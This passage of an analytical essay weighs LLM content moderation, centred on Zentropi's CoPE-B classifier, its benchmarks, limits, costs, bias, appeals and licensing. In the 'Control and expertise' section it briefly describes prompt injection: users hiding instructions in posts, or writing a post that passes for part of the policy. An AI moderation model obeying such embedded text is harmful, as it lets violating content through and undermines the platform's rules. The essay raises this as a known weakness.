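The comparison with Gemma 4 best indicates what Zentropi's training adds, since CoPE-B is the same model with that training added. The training raised the average F1 by 0.05, mostly through better results on toxicity, violence and self-harm, but it made the model worse on drugs and sexual content. CoPE-B is also well behind CoPE-A on sexual content, where nearly a third of CoPE-B's flags are wrong. Zentropi suggests addressing this with a policy that better matches the platform's own labeled examples. A platform that mainly wants to catch drug sales might do just as well with Gemma 4, Google's free model. The comparison leaves out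 the frontier models released since May 2026.

### Remaining limits

CoPE-B still gives only yes-or-no answers, and Zentropi warns that a policy with several labels won't work. So although Meta's whole policy would fit into the model, Meta would have to split it into many labelers, each combining the model with a policy for one kind of content. Checking every post with 20 labelers means 20 decisions per post, which cancels a good part of the savings from a small model. Willner and Chakrabarti's own 2024 hate speech policy has four labels, so it would need splitting too.

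Zentropi optimized the model for US English and says it may do worse in other languages. That is a serious gap for a company like Meta, whose reviewers work in more than 80 languages. The model also can't judge facts that aren't in the text it receives, so it can't identify misinformation unless someone supplies the relevant facts.

CoPE has no published fairness audit. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they hadn't systematically checked whether CoPE-A treats demographic groups differently. They suggested that contradictory training might reduce some biases, but nobody has shown that it does. In May 2026, Zentropi described its evaluation of bias as ongoing. An audit should look for gaps like the one Wang and Song found for women. Zentropi discourages using CoPE-B for high-stakes moderation decisions without human review.

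### Fast models and slow ones

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, also applies whatever policy it is given. It takes more time and computing than CoPE because it writes out its reasoning before it decides, but this gives moderators an explanation to check, which CoPE doesn't provide.

ROOST recommends using the two kinds of model together, as it says OpenAI did when it launched gpt-oss-safeguard. A fast classifier checks everything and passes the hard cases to a slower model. CoPE can help pick out the hard cases because it produces a probability with each answer, and a platform can treat probabilities near the middle as doubtful. If the slower model costs one cent per decision, sending it 1% of a billion daily posts would cost $100,000 a day, compared with $10 million for sending it all of them.

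The slower model never receives violating posts that the fast one confidently approves. It also needs to be better than the fast one at hard cases, and the published scores don't show that gpt-oss-safeguard is. In Zentropi's tests, it did worse than CoPE-B on every subject except sexual content. A platform might do better with a stronger reasoning model for the second stage, and could afford to run one on so few posts.

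### The missing benchmark

ROOST tested CoPE-B's speed and found that it takes well under a second per decision, even with a long policy. ROOST also praised Zentropi's accuracy testing as rigorous and transparent, but reported that safety teams lack reliable benchmarks for comparing moderation models. The problem is worse for models that accept any policy, because the right answer for a post depends on which policy the model is given. Most public datasets don't include the instructions their labelers followed.

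Ordinary accuracy scores can also hide a failure to follow the policy. Suppose that 30 of 100 posts break a strict policy, and 20 of those 30 also break a more lenient one. A model that always applies the strict policy scores an F1 of 1.0 on the strict policy and 0.8 on the lenient one. Its average of 0.9 would beat every model in Zentropi's comparison, even though it ignores the lenient policy.

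The example leaves out steerability, which is how far a model's labels change as they should when the policy text changes. Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had a well-defined measure of it. Zentropi describes better steerability as CoPE-B's main improvement over CoPE-A and promised a separate benchmark to demonstrate it, but doesn't appear to have published one yet. A convincing benchmark would use policies from several platforms, change one clause at a time and have independent readers label the posts. It would count how many of the model's labels changed when they should have and how many changed when they shouldn't have.

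## Is policy writing the key skill, and is a written policy enough?

Willner and Chakrabarti made stronger claims for the importance of policy writing over two years. In January 2024, they treated it as a new craft with few best practices. By December 2025, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a model of their own and argued that a platform now needs people who can write policy, rather than machine-learning experts, to change what its systems enforce. They called policy writing "a skill far more widely distributed among trust and safety professionals". A month later, Willner wrote that drafting clear policies had become the bottleneck, and that AI could help with that as well.

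If AI can draft policies, good wording won't stay scarce for long. The harder parts may be finding posts to test a policy on and deciding what the rule should be. Critics argue that even a well-written policy can't replace the people who interpret it.

### A labeler in an hour

Willner's example comes from January 2026, when people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress real people in photographs. He gave Zentropi's software a description of the requests he wanted to block, along with real examples from X, and it wrote the policy. A solid first draft took half an hour, and refining the edge cases took another half hour.

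He reported that the labeler did well on those examples. He hadn't tried it on a second dataset, where he expected it to be somewhat less accurate. The task was also fairly easy because, as he pointed out, the requests follow distinctive patterns and few people were trying to disguise them. A policy writer can evidently get a usable draft in an hour, but we don't know how well it would handle future requests.

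Willner spent more time finding examples than drafting, even with a prototype AI agent to search for them. Examples are hard to find because violations are rare. If 1% of posts break a rule, someone has to read about 5,000 random posts to find 50 violations. If the labeler catches 45 of those 50, its true recall could still plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. Searching for violations directly is much quicker, but tends to turn up the kinds the searcher already had in mind.

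A platform needs labeled examples more than once. Zentropi advises customers moving from CoPE-A to CoPE-B to revise their policies, because the best phrasing for one model may not suit the other, and to check the revised policies against a "golden" set of labeled examples. It plans a new release every year. So policy staff still have to label some examples themselves, as they did for traditional classifiers.

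### Policies drafted by a model

In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can draft a policy without an expert. Their system, Deep Policy Research, starts from a one-sentence definition of a category. It searches the web, turns what it finds into rules, drops the irrelevant and duplicate ones, and sorts the rest into sections. It then looks for gaps and searches again, for three rounds in all.

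On a public OpenAI dataset, these policies helped two small models classify posts. One model's average F1 rose from 0.75 with the one-sentence definition to 0.79, and the other's rose from 0.81 to 0.83. The harder test involved adverts from Taboola, an advertising company where some of the researchers work, and a detailed policy written by experts. Wu and colleagues replaced one section of the expert policy at a time and had GPT-4o judge the adverts. These were the F1 scores:

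| Type of advert | Section removed | Model-written section | Expert section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentative | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exploitative | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Offensive | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Misleading finance claims | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

On average, the expert sections raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.85, while the model-written ones raised it to 0.75, less than half the gain. The model nearly matched the experts on two types of advert, but for misrepresentation neither the expert section nor the model's helped much. The model did worst on finance claims, which Wu and colleagues attribute to company-specific compliance standards that are hard to find on the open web.

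Llama 3.3, which wrote these sections, is an old model, and a current one would probably do better. But one example points to a limit that better models won't remove. Llama found an article about dead celebrities and wrote that exploitative adverts may use a dead celebrity's image for financial gain. The matching expert rule bans pictures of well-known people who died in the last six months. A better model might also suggest six months, but it couldn't learn from the web whether this company would prefer a year, so somebody at the company has to decide.

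Chakrabarti and colleagues are therefore right that much of the work has moved from engineers to policy staff, but AI is already taking over the drafting. Policy staff still have to decide what the platform wants and check that the model does it, and it isn't clear that many people are good at this. Even Chakrabarti and colleagues found their own method of reaching clear policies "still quite time consuming".

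### Control and expertise

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a prompt can't govern a model reliably. A general-purpose LLM prioritizes its developer's instructions over those of the platform using it, so a platform that puts its rules in a prompt is adding to a set of instructions it doesn't control. Users can also hide instructions to the model in their posts.

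This objection applies less to CoPE, which a platform can run on its own machines with no other company's instructions above the policy. But CoPE-B receives the policy and the post in a single message, so a user could try to write a post that passes for part of the policy. Zentropi has published no test of this. Neumann and colleagues are right that a prompt offers no guarantee, but Willner's stories about Facebook suggest that human reviewers don't offer one either.

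Neumann and colleagues' argument about expertise is harder to answer. On a large platform, specialists draft a policy and then adjust it with moderators and outside experts, and the discussion shapes how everyone understands it. With policy-as-prompt, all of that has to fit into one text written for a machine. In self-governing communities, volunteers who stop applying the rules themselves lose the knowledge they need to revise them. They may also start phrasing the rules to suit the model, so the technology gradually shapes the community's norms. The researchers conclude that LLMs should only assist people's decisions.

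Coded language is a good example of what such a community might lose. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes posts in which a juice-box emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A policy writer can add the emoji to a policy in a minute, but someone has to notice what it means first, usually a person who reads a lot of posts. Willner deleted posts by hand before he drafted Facebook's standards.

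But policy writers who study a model's mistakes still read posts, and probably a more instructive selection of them. Volunteer moderation is also less communal than it sounds. In the talk that Iyer published, Willner said that a few thousand people moderate half of Reddit because the work amounts to a full-time job. He thought that LLMs might make moderation manageable for networks of independently run servers, such as Mastodon. Neither he nor Neumann and colleagues offer evidence from a community that has switched to LLM moderation, so it is hard to say how much expertise a community would lose.

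### Accuracy and legitimacy

Huang (2024) argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* that researchers pay too much attention to accuracy. Platforms have power over people's speech without a constitution or an election to justify it, so they need to make decisions that people can accept as legitimate. In easy cases, which have clear answers, that means being accurate, fast and open. In hard cases, where reasonable people disagree, it means giving good reasons and letting the user take part. Huang would use LLMs mainly to separate hard cases from easy ones, explain decisions, gather context for human reviewers and help users participate. He also considered LLMs too slow and expensive to be of much use on easy cases, but cheaper models have since weakened that point.

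Chakrabarti and colleagues make a similar distinction when they exclude policies that independent readers apply differently. But a post can be easy to classify and still be a hard case in Huang's sense. Facebook once removed the Pulitzer-winning photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Willner treats this as another classification problem, like the breastfeeding photographs. Yet the picture clearly falls under a simple ban on pictures of naked children. A model applying that ban would probably flag it with high confidence, so a system that sends only doubtful cases to a person would probably not send this one.

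Bernard reports that studies by Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School, published since 2022, found that people generally trust automated moderation less than human moderation. His team then asked people to imagine that a platform had removed their post. They again rated LLM moderators below human ones, but LLMs built trust when they explained the decision and helped people understand the rules. The removal was imagined, and people may distrust a system even if it makes fewer mistakes. Still, the result fits Huang's view that the best role for an LLM may be to support moderation decisions rather than make them.

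Willner accepts that better classification won't settle what the rules should be. At Harvard, he predicted more fighting about values, because the choice of values matters more once a platform can enforce them. Chakrabarti and colleagues likewise wrote that platforms would no longer be able to use technical limits as an excuse for inaction. Grok is an early example. In 2024, Willner had argued that the public overrated bad values as an explanation for bad moderation, but in 2026 he wrote that platforms that failed to stop the kind of abuse seen with Grok had simply decided not to. Even with a good policy and a cheap model to apply it, moderation still depends on whether the platform wants to use them.

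### Biases that stay fixed

Willner concedes that LLMs have biases, but argues that a model's biases stay the same, so engineers can study and correct them, while nobody can identify the biases of a constantly changing workforce. This is a good argument for a model like CoPE, which a platform can download and keep unchanged. It is weaker for a commercial service whose owner keeps updating the model.

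Somebody also has to do the studying and correcting. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites leaked documents showing that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. EFF adds that researchers in the region still reported overzealous moderation five years later. Those algorithms predate LLM moderation. A written policy is quicker to correct, but that only helps if the platform looks for the problem.

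A fixed bias also affects the same people every time. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), a report from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), warns of an "algorithmic monoculture" in which a few underlying models shape moderation across many platforms. Chakrabarti and colleagues hope instead that many communities will enforce different policies through one model. Both could happen at once, because communities with different policies would still share the model's misreadings.

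The difference matters for appeals. If a human reviewer gets 70 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and all 70 users appeal to a second reviewer who makes mistakes at the same rate but independently, about five errors survive. If a model makes 70 errors and hears the appeals itself, all 70 might survive. Real reviewers share some prejudices, so human appeals would work less well than in this example, but it still supports EFF's recommendation that people decide appeals and that users be able to supply context. ECNL, which thanks Willner among its report's contributors, would also keep LLMs mostly in supporting roles, such as sorting simple cases and speeding up appeals.

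### The people who do the work

Willner argued on moral grounds that people shouldn't have to moderate content if a machine can. He compared improving moderators' pay and care to designing a better radiation suit when a robot could do the work. He also noted that hiring moderators for their cultural knowledge often means asking the targets of abuse to read it.

Just Security and EFF reply that people also suffer when they prepare training data for AI. Just Security cites a 2023 *TIME* investigation, which found that OpenAI had used a firm in Kenya to label tens of thousands of items, some describing child abuse and torture. That harm is serious, but the difference in scale supports Willner, because moderators review far more posts. Meta's 15,000 reviewers would get through 15 million a day if each made a thousand decisions. The benefit is less certain for the reviewers who remain. Willner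 says that much of what moderators see is dull, and if models handle those posts, a larger share of what people review may be disturbing.

### The missing explanations

Willner expected LLMs to explain their decisions, which traditional classifiers can't do. He told his Harvard audience that an LLM could record its reasons for every decision, and that a model's reasoning had once changed his mind about a case. According to Bernard, Willner still listed explanations among the benefits of LLMs in a 2025 keynote. But CoPE outputs only a 0 or a 1. In December 2025, Chakrabarti and colleagues said they would look into adding explanations over the next year, and CoPE-B came out five months later without them.

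CoPE gives users slightly more information than a traditional classifier. Each labeler applies one written policy, so a platform can show users the policy their post supposedly broke. The platform can't tell them which clause the model relied on, or how the model understood the post. Another LLM could write an explanation afterward, but it would be guessing at CoPE's reasons. Willner argues that it doesn't matter whether a model's stated reasons reflect its actual reasoning, as long as they help people fix the policy. The difference matters more to a user who is appealing, because rebutting a reason that played no part in the decision may not change the result.

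Just Security expected explanations to make moderation much easier for outsiders to audit. A platform that wants explanations for outside audits still needs a slower model such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Censorship and the license

Just Security also warned that LLMs could make censorship more efficient, naming India's ruling party and the governments of China, Russia and Iran as likely users. Willner described the technology as a way of sorting things into piles, whatever the piles are for, and he too expected people to use it for censorship and surveillance. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a Freedom House finding that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to remove disfavored speech with machine learning.

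They proposed a license as a safeguard, and said they were releasing CoPE-A under OpenRAIL, a type of license that lets people use and adapt a model but can forbid particular uses. For models like theirs, they suggested a version that bans mass surveillance and lets the developer restrict access after a violation. Zentropi then released CoPE-B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license with no such ban. The company only lists surveillance among the model's "discouraged uses", and says it chose Apache 2.0 so that all AI-powered platforms could have access.

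A government that censors its citizens would probably ignore either license, and Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledged that enforcement would be difficult. But they argued that explicit restrictions could create accountability in countries that respect the rule of law. With CoPE-B, Zentropi has given up the chance to hold, for example, a European or American company accountable for using the model in a surveillance product.

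### The Oversight Board's consultation

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, had not settled many of these questions when it opened a consultation on them on October 1, 2026. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asked for public comments on how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, and how to handle appeals and audits. The Board promised a report with guidance for all companies. It will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's LLM enforcement system, which could give it better evidence than most outside researchers have.
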